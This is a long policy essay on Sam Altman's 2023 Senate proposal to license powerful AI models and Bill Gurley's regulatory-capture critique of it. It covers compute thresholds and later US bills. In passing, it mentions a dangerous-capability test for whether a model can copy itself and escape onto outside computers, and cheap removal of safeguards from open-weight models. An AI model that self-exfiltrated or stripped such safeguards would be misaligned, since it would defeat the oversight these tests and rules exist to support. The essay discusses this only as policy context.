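# Bill Gurley's critique of Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and AI licensing proposals

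## What Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. Four months later, in a talk called "2,851 Miles", the American venture capitalist Bill Gurley used that testimony as an example of leading companies seeking rules that protect them from competitors.

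The hearing took place on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI systems. Senators of both parties repeatedly brought up social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. They were mostly friendly to Altman. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the session.

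### The three-part plan

Altman discussed licensing in only one sentence of his opening statement, saying that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models above some threshold of capability. A licensing rule prohibits an activity without permission from a public body, which can later withdraw that permission.

Altman gave details when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". First, Altman said, he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. Second, he would base those standards on what he called dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular harmful things and which it would have to pass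 before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he would require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether the model met the stated thresholds. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people.

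Altman's plan might have required developers to get approval before building a model, not only before selling it. His opening statement covered "development and release", and when Hawley asked about a proposed six-month pause in training the largest models, Altman said the important things were audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training.

Marcus, who was no ally of OpenAI, agreed with much of this. Before Altman laid out his plan, Marcus had told Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. His own list of proposals for Kennedy began with a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's and a monitoring agency that could recall products.

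Altman seems to have added the agency to his proposal during the hearing itself. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), his written statement for the session, proposed no new agency. In it, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for full compliance. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write the safety standards and update them regularly.

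In his written testimony, Altman offered registration as an alternative to licensing. A company that must register can carry on once it has told the authority what it is building, whereas one that needs a licence must wait for approval, which the authority may refuse. Altman did not distinguish the two carefully, though, and a few lines later he wrote about "licensing regulations on a global scale".

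On 22 June, Altman sent written replies to the senators' follow-up questions, and these no longer presented registration as an alternative to licensing. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where licences are normal. He listed as unsettled how exactly to define the models in scope and how to avoid burdening smaller firms with unnecessary regulation. His proposal can therefore look mild or strong depending on which statement is quoted. The written testimony supports a mild reading, in which a developer might only have to register, while the answer to Kennedy supports a strong one.

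### Which models would need a licence

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and told Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman described two kinds of threshold. He said the easiest would be based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but he was not sure it was the best. The compute threshold would have to change, and in particular to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms, since a developer could then reach the same abilities with less computing.

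Altman preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant. Altman would rather have sent a considered list later, but when pressed he named the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, and he did not know how far off that was. Yet he had already told Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was the power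 of these models to manipulate and persuade, with an election coming the next year. Marcus had also cited a paper, unpublished at the time, on language models that changed their users' views. Taken literally, a threshold of "can influence a person's beliefs" would probably have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and some weaker models too.

It would be unfair to hold Altman to the wording of an off-the-cuff answer. His June replies were closer to what he told Hirono. They said the rules would apply to models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". That describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and sets the threshold somewhere above the products already on sale. Still, the two versions differ greatly, and the scheme's scope depended on who drafted that clause.

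Altman was more consistent about whom he wanted to protect from regulation. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models, or researchers working at a smaller scale. (In this debate, "open source" usually refers to trained models that anyone can download and run, which people now call open-weight.) He said developers of less capable models could work under "a different framework".

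Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked Altman what could go wrong with a regulatory agency. Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He added that startups and open-source projects would "still need" to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm, but he did not specify the rules.

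The exemption applied to models below the threshold, not to startups as such. A new company that trained a model above it would need the same licence as OpenAI. OpenAI's founders described the exemption more generously in a blog post that Quartz quoted, saying that companies and open-source projects could build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Quartz found it unclear which models that meant.

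### Nuclear plants, and a market with few builders

Senators drew the comparison between an AI licence and a licence for a nuclear plant. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, Altman said "Yes" and added, "We've been calling for this." Graham then proposed an agency that could issue a licence and take it away, so that a careless company might lose its business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

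Welch made the same comparison near the end of the first round of questions, saying that you don't build an AI system without a licence, just as you don't build a reactor without one. Altman called it "a great analogy". Welch's version had no threshold, and Altman did not add one, although he had described his exemptions to Welch only minutes earlier. Altman himself brought up a different nuclear precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he cited to Durbin as evidence that countries can set common rules for a dangerous technology.

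Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried about who would own the technology. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and that Google backed Anthropic, a rival developer, while building its own products. Altman expected many people to develop models but only "a relatively small number of providers" to work at the leading edge. He saw "benefits and danger" in that. A government would have fewer developers to watch closely, he said, but there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice and to try different ideas.

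A critic could read this as a market leader praising a market with few rivals. But Altman attributed the small number of companies to the resources needed to train a frontier model, and those would be needed with or without a licence. His remedy was wide access, with thousands of businesses able to pay to build products on OpenAI's models. He also wanted "incredible scrutiny" of the companies that made the models. Booker was not convinced. He had heard earlier technologies promoted with promises of democratisation, and he thought this one would probably stay with a few players who already controlled a great deal.

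### Objections in the room

Several people at the hearing raised the danger that Gurley would later describe. Marcus did so most directly when Welch asked him about perils, naming regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs at the public's expense. He said the government might appear to act while nothing really changed, and might shut out small companies with burdens so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Marcus did not accuse Altman of seeking this. He said he fully agreed with the answer Altman had just given, and he still wanted an agency, but one designed to prevent capture. Later in the session he told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the risks was plain to someone sitting beside him.

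Hawley was less hopeful about agency design. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and had been for a hundred years. He suggested that Congress instead create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, alone or in a class action. Altman thought people could probably sue already, but welcomed clearer law. Marcus objected that litigation can last a decade or more, and that courts had no good way to deal with misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is itself a powerful tool. Although he did not press the point, his proposal may also appeal to anyone worried about competition, because new companies would not need permission to start, though they would need money for lawyers.

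Blumenthal, who was open to an agency, warned of monopoly, saying that rules "can enable the big guys to get bigger" and keep out competitors. His larger worry came from two decades as Connecticut's attorney general. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. This problem differs from capture, because a regulator can be honest and still know too little to judge what a company tells it.

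Montgomery opposed a new agency on other grounds. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, in which existing regulators would enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology itself, she said, "I don't think so." She did not want to delay action on present harms. She accepted that some tools might need licences ("potentially, yes"), and when Booker questioned her, she agreed that she could imagine a specialised agency being needed in time. IBM was also an incumbent, a company already established in its market, so the incumbents at the hearing did not all want the same regulation.

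### What the Senate did next

The subcommittee held another hearing on 25 July, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), subtitled "Principles for Regulation". On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework for an AI law. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections in his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023).

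The short outline from Senator Blumenthal's office put licensing first. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with other authorities, perhaps including state attorneys general. The senators evidently remembered the warnings from May, because they wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns". The outline also included Hawley's proposal for lawsuits.

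This was much tougher than what Altman had described. The senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a covered model, so OpenAI would have needed a licence for a product it was already selling, although Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for later systems. They also covered models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition, regardless of the models' general ability, which was closer to Montgomery's approach. They included no exemption for startups, researchers or open-source projects.

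At a hearing on 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for licensing. The law firm Kramer Levin reported that the witnesses that day thought the framework was a good start but wanted more. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). Congress never enacted the framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which is based on a copy from September 2024. By May 2025, however, Altman was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

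As of December 2026 no federal agency licenses AI models in the United States. Congress has had several weaker or narrower measures before it this year:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, "could become" the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, wrote Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. In late August one of its supporters was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
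- A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, reported Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

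The Senate draft is closest to the plan Altman gave Kennedy. But a power to block models is weaker than a licensing requirement if companies may release their models until the government objects.

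## What Gurley said and the cases he argued from

In mid-September 2023, within days of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, Gurley gave a talk called "2,851 Miles" at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference tied to the technology podcast *All-In*. The title is the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune report, describes Gurley asking the audience to yell "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", which they did with enthusiasm. Gurley based his argument on an economic theory and four stories from telecoms and health care. He turned to Altman late in the 24-minute talk, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

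### Stigler's theory and Gurley's definition

The theory came from George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who won the Nobel prize in 1982. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. The state's help is valuable to an industry because the state can compel people to do things, which no company can. In return, the industry provides political parties with votes and money. His central claim was that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for that industry's benefit.

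The economist George Stigler listed four favours an industry may want from government: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. He thought an industry would usually prefer control of entry to a subsidy, because it would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer. As an example of such control, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1966, although freight grew enormously and truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

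Stigler held that such grants of power cost the rest of the community more than the industry gains. The public tolerates them because each voter loses too little to make discovering and fighting them worthwhile, while the industry has a strong incentive to organise.

Stigler called a licence "an effective barrier to entry" because working without one is a crime. His statistical work on licensing tested which groups obtain it, not how far a licence reduces competition, and the results were weak. For eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers, he tested whether states licensed an occupation sooner if it was larger or more concentrated in cities. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results "are not robust".

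Stigler also didn't think the biggest firms always benefit most from regulation. Politicians consider votes as well as output, so small firms have more influence over a regulated industry than they would have in an open market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Those small refiners were already in business, though, and a company that doesn't exist yet has no votes. Gurley's slogan about incumbents therefore fits the theory if "incumbent" means everyone already in the market, but less well if it means only the market leader.

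Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the term "regulatory capture", though readers now identify the article with the idea. Gurley used the term for cases in which a special interest takes priority over the general interest and society suffers a net loss. He named three channels: money, access to politicians, and the "revolving door", the movement of people between government posts and industry jobs.

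The net-loss condition makes Gurley's charge harder to prove. Under his definition, a licence that helped OpenAI against its rivals would not count as capture if the public gained more in safety than it lost in competition. To show capture, a critic has to estimate both the gain and the loss, and Gurley's four cases concern the losses.

Economists who admire Stigler think his famous line goes too far. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, made it the leading example of how Stigler "overclaims". In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way*, the economist Luigi Zingales offered the Motor Vehicle Safety Act as a counterexample from Stigler's time. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had pushed for the Act, and the car industry "hated every piece of it". Zingales's guest Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's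 theory, said he did not hold the extreme view either.

Peltzman's own position bears more closely on AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The 2010 banking reforms aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. On this account, incumbents can benefit without anyone corrupting a regulator, because a fixed cost is a smaller burden for a company with large revenues.

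### Four cases, and how far they resemble a licence

Gurley's first case involved Tropos Networks, a company backed by his venture capital firm, Benchmark, whose equipment could spread Wi-Fi across a city. He said hundreds of mayors were excited by the idea of free Wi-Fi downtown. By his account, Verizon and Comcast then sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature to stop Philadelphia from offering it, and won bills that protected them from challengers like Tropos. Similar laws followed elsewhere, in more than 22 states by his count.

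Blair Levin, who led the federal government's National Broadband Plan, told the podcast *Community Broadband Bits* that the plan had urged Congress to override state laws restricting city networks, although he never expected Congress to do it. Philadelphia is a less clear example of these laws blocking a network, because Verizon agreed to let the city go ahead despite the 2004 state law. The internet provider EarthLink built a network there, partly with Tropos equipment, but gave it up in 2008 after too few customers signed up.

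The Wi-Fi laws restricted what cities could do, but did not require anyone to obtain a licence. Tropos could still sell its equipment, but it lost potential customers. The laws were an example of the third of Stigler's favours, a measure against a substitute. Stigler gave a close parallel from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

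The second case was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to encourage competition and new technology. Gurley said that the top four companies' market share rose from 48% to 85% within five years, and that telecom equipment's share of venture capital fell from 15% to under 1% within ten.

The Act is a poor example of regulation that keeps newcomers out. It barred states from keeping private companies out of the telephone business and required established local carriers to lease parts of their networks to rivals. The 85% figure appears to be the four largest companies' share of the country's local telephone lines, which rose mostly because regional companies merged. Most households had only one local telephone company to choose from both before and after the mergers. Gurley could answer that each merger removed a company that might have expanded into its neighbour's territory,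 and that a law which promised competition should have produced some, but that would be an argument for stricter merger control. The drop in venture capital can't be attributed to the Act alone, because the technology crash of 2000 fell in the middle of his ten-year period.

The third case, health records, is closer to licensing. The 2009 stimulus law offered doctors up to $44,000 each for adopting electronic records if they used certified software and demonstrated "meaningful use" of it. Gurley argued that the list of required features suited Epic Systems, a large established vendor. Epic's chief executive, Judith Faulkner, was a political donor and sat on a federal advisory committee on health technology. Startups usually begin with a simple product that does one thing well, and such a product could not qualify.

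Gurley also complained that the Justice Department had imposed large fines on Epic's smaller competitors for falling short of the requirements. At least one of the largest such cases involved a more serious allegation than a missing feature. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million in 2017 to settle claims that it had obtained its certification by hiding its software's failings from the certifier.

A doctor could still buy uncertified software but would lose the subsidy and, later, some Medicare income, so certification worked like a licence enforced by a financial penalty instead of a ban. The case is relevant to Altman's plan because of who wrote the test. In his written testimony, Altman wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to set AI safety standards, and an incumbent's staff would be obvious candidates. If a standard described how OpenAI builds models instead of what a safe model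 must not do, a rival's model with a different design could fail it despite being just as safe.

Covid antigen tests were the fourth case and the only one in which a company needed permission to sell. Gurley said Germany had validated 96 vendors and that a test there cost about 75 euro cents. The FDA had authorised only a few, and American pharmacies charged several times as much. He pointed out that the FDA official in charge of these authorisations had worked for Abbott, one of the main American suppliers. That is a possible conflict of interest, but it does not show that the official favoured anyone.

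The German number is how many products passed, out of 122 that a German government institute evaluated. Manufacturers could sell these tests in Europe on their own declaration that the products met the rules, and the institute checked them afterwards. So Germany had more sellers and lower prices, but about a fifth of the evaluated products were not sensitive enough. The FDA checked tests before they could be sold, and Americans had fewer to choose from and paid more for them.

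This is the strongest of Gurley's cases against a licence, but it leaves open whether the argument holds for more dangerous products. During an epidemic, allowing some bad cheap tests onto the market may well be worth it, because a missed infection does limited harm and the authorities can withdraw the product. Altman had proposed licensing for models that might help someone create a novel biological agent. If a single bad product could do damage on that scale, checking products after release would be much less attractive, however many competitors it allowed.

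Gurley picked cases in which he thought regulation had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often it does. A few days after the talk, a reader of the technology newsletter Not Boring objected that Gurley had judged Washington as a whole from a few egregious examples. The cases do show that incumbents sometimes get rules written in their favour, and that these rules can look like public service. Determining whether Altman was attempting the same thing requires evidence about OpenAI.

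### What he said about Altman

Gurley said very little about Altman himself. According to Mollman, he put a New York Times report of the May testimony on the screen, told the audience that Altman was "just getting started" and added, "He wants regulation, too."

He then widened the charge to "the incumbents" who were hurrying to meet with the government. He said they were spreading "a negative open-source message" that he thought was neither accurate nor fair, and doing so "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". He called Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to download, "super interesting". Mollman explained that more startups can challenge the leaders if capable models are openly available.

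The first accusation, that Altman wanted regulation, was plainly true. The second is about motive, and the testimony on the screen does not support it well, because Altman had told the senators he did not want to slow down open-source efforts. Mollman quoted better evidence from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told The Verge in March 2023 that open-sourcing very powerful AI "is a bad idea". Sutskever predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

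That remark only partly supports Gurley. Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work closed, and a company may keep its methods secret for competitive reasons without wanting the law to stop others from publishing theirs. Gurley's "precisely because" implies a single motive, but Sutskever also argued, evidently sincerely, that such models would one day make it easy to cause a great deal of harm.

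In Mollman's account, Gurley doesn't mention the threshold in Altman's proposal or the lighter treatment for smaller companies and open-source projects. Mollman added Altman's assurance to startups. Gurley's omission is a serious gap in his argument, because a rule that covers every developer could affect new companies very differently from one that covers only the few most capable models, and Gurley's slogan doesn't distinguish between the two.

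People often credit Gurley with two other remarks from the session. One compared Altman's proposed agency to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the other warned that regulation would make the software industry resemble the drug industry. Both came in the onstage discussion after his talk, and one of the podcast's hosts may well have made them. The hosts had discussed similar topics four months earlier. Metacast's *E129* (2023), a listing for their 19 May episode, describes a discussion of the Senate hearing that covered regulatory capture and how AI relates to nuclear power.

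As a remedy, Gurley wanted the law to require what OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political spending, does voluntarily, so that everyone would know "the minute a check lands". This would expose donations, one of his three channels, but would not address the fixed costs that Peltzman described, which favour large companies even when no money changes hands.

### Steve Blank's reply and Gurley's own stake

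Gurley closed by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. The entrepreneur and teacher Steve Blank thought this was bad advice for many founders. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, Blank agreed that incumbents rig regulated markets, and went further than Gurley in listing how they do it. But a startup in medicine, banking or energy cannot stay away from government. Blank told founders to plan their lobbying "from day one", to work out who influences whom, and to choose investors with experience of regulated markets.

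Gurley cited companies that had challenged protected industries and won: Uber against local taxi licensing, Airbnb against zoning laws, Tesla against state rules on car dealerships, and SpaceX against the established suppliers of military launches. In his view, winning gives a company strong protection from later challengers, because they have to go through the same struggle.

Uber and Airbnb are doubtful precedents for an AI company that needs a licence. Both signed up large numbers of customers while officials were still arguing about whether their services were legal, and those customers became a political force. A developer that needed approval before releasing a model, or even before training it, would have no customers to lobby for it. SpaceX is a better example for Blank, because it needs federal licences for its commercial launches and still overtook its older rivals.

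On AI, Blank largely agreed with Gurley. In a closing note he recalled that in 1921 AT&T persuaded the government that telephone service was a natural monopoly, which gave the company 63 years of protection. He suggested this as "a possible proxy" for why AI incumbents had gone to Congress, and wrote that they "want to lock-in their lead". He offered no other evidence about OpenAI. The comparison is loose because AT&T argued openly that competition was inefficient, whereas Altman told the senators there had to be enough developers to give consumers a choice.

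Gurley had a financial interest in the subject too. Benchmark makes money when young companies take business from established ones, and he had invested in Uber, Grubhub and Zillow. He had also sat on Uber's board, as Blank noted, so he had once stood to make a great deal of money if Uber could overcome taxi licensing. Mollman observed that venture capitalists in general might gain if AI startups could challenge the leaders more easily. It is less clear how active Gurley still was as an investor. In May 2023 Fortune ran an interview about why he had "stepped back from Benchmark", yet Ferriss (2025), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, still introduced him as a general partner there.

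None of this refutes Gurley, and someone who has fought incumbents in state legislatures knows things about lobbying that a disinterested observer may not. But he asked his audience to distrust Altman's case for regulation because OpenAI stood to gain from it. By that standard, they also had reason to discount an investor's case against regulation.

### Gurley in 2026

By 2026 Gurley had a second worry. According to the transcript of his guest appearance on *All-In* on 29 May 2026, he said he did not know which he feared more, "the regulatory capture or this second theory I call the Dr. Frankenstein theory". The episode's listed topics included a possible crackdown on open source and whether Anthropic believes it is creating a superior species.

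The name and the topic suggest that Gurley meant developers who sincerely believe they are creating a new and greater kind of being. If so, he had moderated his view of developers' motives since 2023, when he attributed the incumbents' warnings about open source to fear of competition. Developers might ask for the same licence whether they believe their own warnings or only want to get rid of their rivals.

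## Whether a licence would have kept competitors out

The effect of Altman's plan on competitors has to be judged separately from his motives, because a licence can keep rivals out, or fail to, regardless of why it was proposed. The United States never adopted the plan, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from the models that challengers have trained since 2023 and from the weaker rules that the European Union and California have adopted.

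### How a licence favours companies that already have one

The most familiar mechanism is the fixed cost that Peltzman described. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, audits and legal work. That adds 5% to the costs of a developer that spends $100 million on training a model, but it doubles the costs of one that spends $5 million, which has to raise the extra money before it has sold anything. A simpler model might need fewer tests, which would narrow the difference, but lawyers and paperwork cost about the same for everyone.

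Delay is harder to quantify. If every developer waited six months for approval, they would still reach the market in the same order, though established ones could sell older, licensed models in the meantime. The waits would probably differ, because an examiner who has already approved several models from one company knows its methods. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, concedes that product approval can favour "larger, older producers", because companies that apply often tend to get faster decisions and have less to prove.

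Official discretion is a further risk, especially for small companies. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) mentions that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month earlier, although the country had no AI licensing law. Anthropic recovered, and by December its Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among proprietary models in a comparison in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A startup with one product might not have lasted until then.

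An agency would also need tests, and the leading companies have already written some. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework setting out which abilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes limits on who may use which models, suggests reusing those thresholds and evaluations. A new agency short of expertise would probably start with them too. Many of the controls suit a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can watch users, block requests and switch the model off.

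Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how others use downloaded weights, recall them, or stop users from removing the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at "a few thousand dollars in compute". A licence that required a developer to monitor use, or to withdraw a model on request, would therefore amount to a ban on open weights above the threshold.

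A developer might instead weaken the dangerous ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese startup Moonshot AI measured and reduced its model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. An agency that set its limit halfway between the two models' scores would still have refused the new model.

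### Which models a compute line would catch

Altman answered this concern by proposing a threshold that would spare smaller developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

The figures from 2023 supported this. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Llama 2, the open model that Gurley praised, had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers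 to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ operations, roughly 120 times Llama 2's total.

Recent open-weight models are much closer to it. Most of the large ones use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, so the estimate counts only the active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the figures for two leading examples. The *Kimi K3* model card gives the parameters for a third, but Moonshot AI did not disclose how many tokens it used for training, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The last row of the table assumes that Moonshot used as many as DeepSeek.

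| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |

None of the four models would have reached the American threshold. Kimi K3 would reach it only with about 160 trillion training tokens. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls 3% short of it, but the estimate leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, so the real total may be higher. Kimi K3 passes it at about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than its much smaller predecessor used. Whether the strongest open-weight challengers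 would need a licence therefore depends on which threshold applies.

A fixed compute threshold would also fall relative to the market as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. The paper cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason.

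Officials could also lower the threshold, as Altman told Ossoff they would have to. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without full approval from the Parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that other regulators have similar flexibility. The strictest of the proposed international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would require licensing or monitoring from 10²² operations. Llama 2 used 84 times as much. No government has adopted anything like that, but a startup planning a three-year project has to consider where the threshold might be by the end.

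More efficient training helps challengers stay below a compute threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a new base model performed on par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro while activating at most 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion, which cut the computing needed per training token to about a third. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier abilities below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or giving a model more computing time to answer. It estimates that an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might then take only 10²⁴. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that diminishing returns from larger training runs will put frontier abilities within reach of developers with little money.

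Cheap training helps small companies avoid a licence only while the law counts computing operations. If cheap models can do dangerous things, a compute threshold no longer protects the public, and officials have a reason to replace it with the capability threshold that Altman preferred from the start. A company that trained a frontier model for $5 million would then need a licence despite its small budget, and would pay the 100% surcharge from the invented example. This is a better argument for Gurley's side than any he made himself, because it applies to the companies most likely to undercut the leaders.

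### What each side of the scholarly debate concedes

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which appeared two months after the hearing, is the main scholarly case for licensing. It distinguishes a licence to deploy a model, which resembles the approval of a medicine, from a licence to develop one. It argues that a development licence could be a useful addition because someone might steal or leak a dangerous model before its release. But it would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other rules seem inadequate, and it acknowledges that licensing the systems of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. This position matches what Altman told Hirono and counts against the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which covered GPT-4.

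*Certified Safe* concedes that approval rules may concentrate development in large organisations, and that successful lobbying by those organisations is only one way this could happen. On this view, Gurley could be right about the effect of a licence even if he is wrong about why anyone proposed it.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) cites Altman's call for an agency and predicts that licensing would raise "an insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers. That may be right for a licence that covers every chatbot, but it is wrong for one that applies only above 10²⁶, a threshold that no model in the table would have had to cross. The paper also expects entrenched incumbents to end up with harsher duties, so even by its own account licensing would burden them as well as protect them. It draws on the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel, who argues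 that the EU's AI Act raises the cost of entry and spreads its burdens unevenly.

The critics' alternatives also risk regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that any threshold for models quickly goes out of date, and that developers now change their models almost every week. It considers regulating whole companies instead, and treats the danger of capture under such a scheme as a crucial question. Regulating only large companies would spare the startup with the cheap, capable model, but it would also leave that model unchecked.

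### What Europe and California adopted

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get a licence or other permission before releasing a model.

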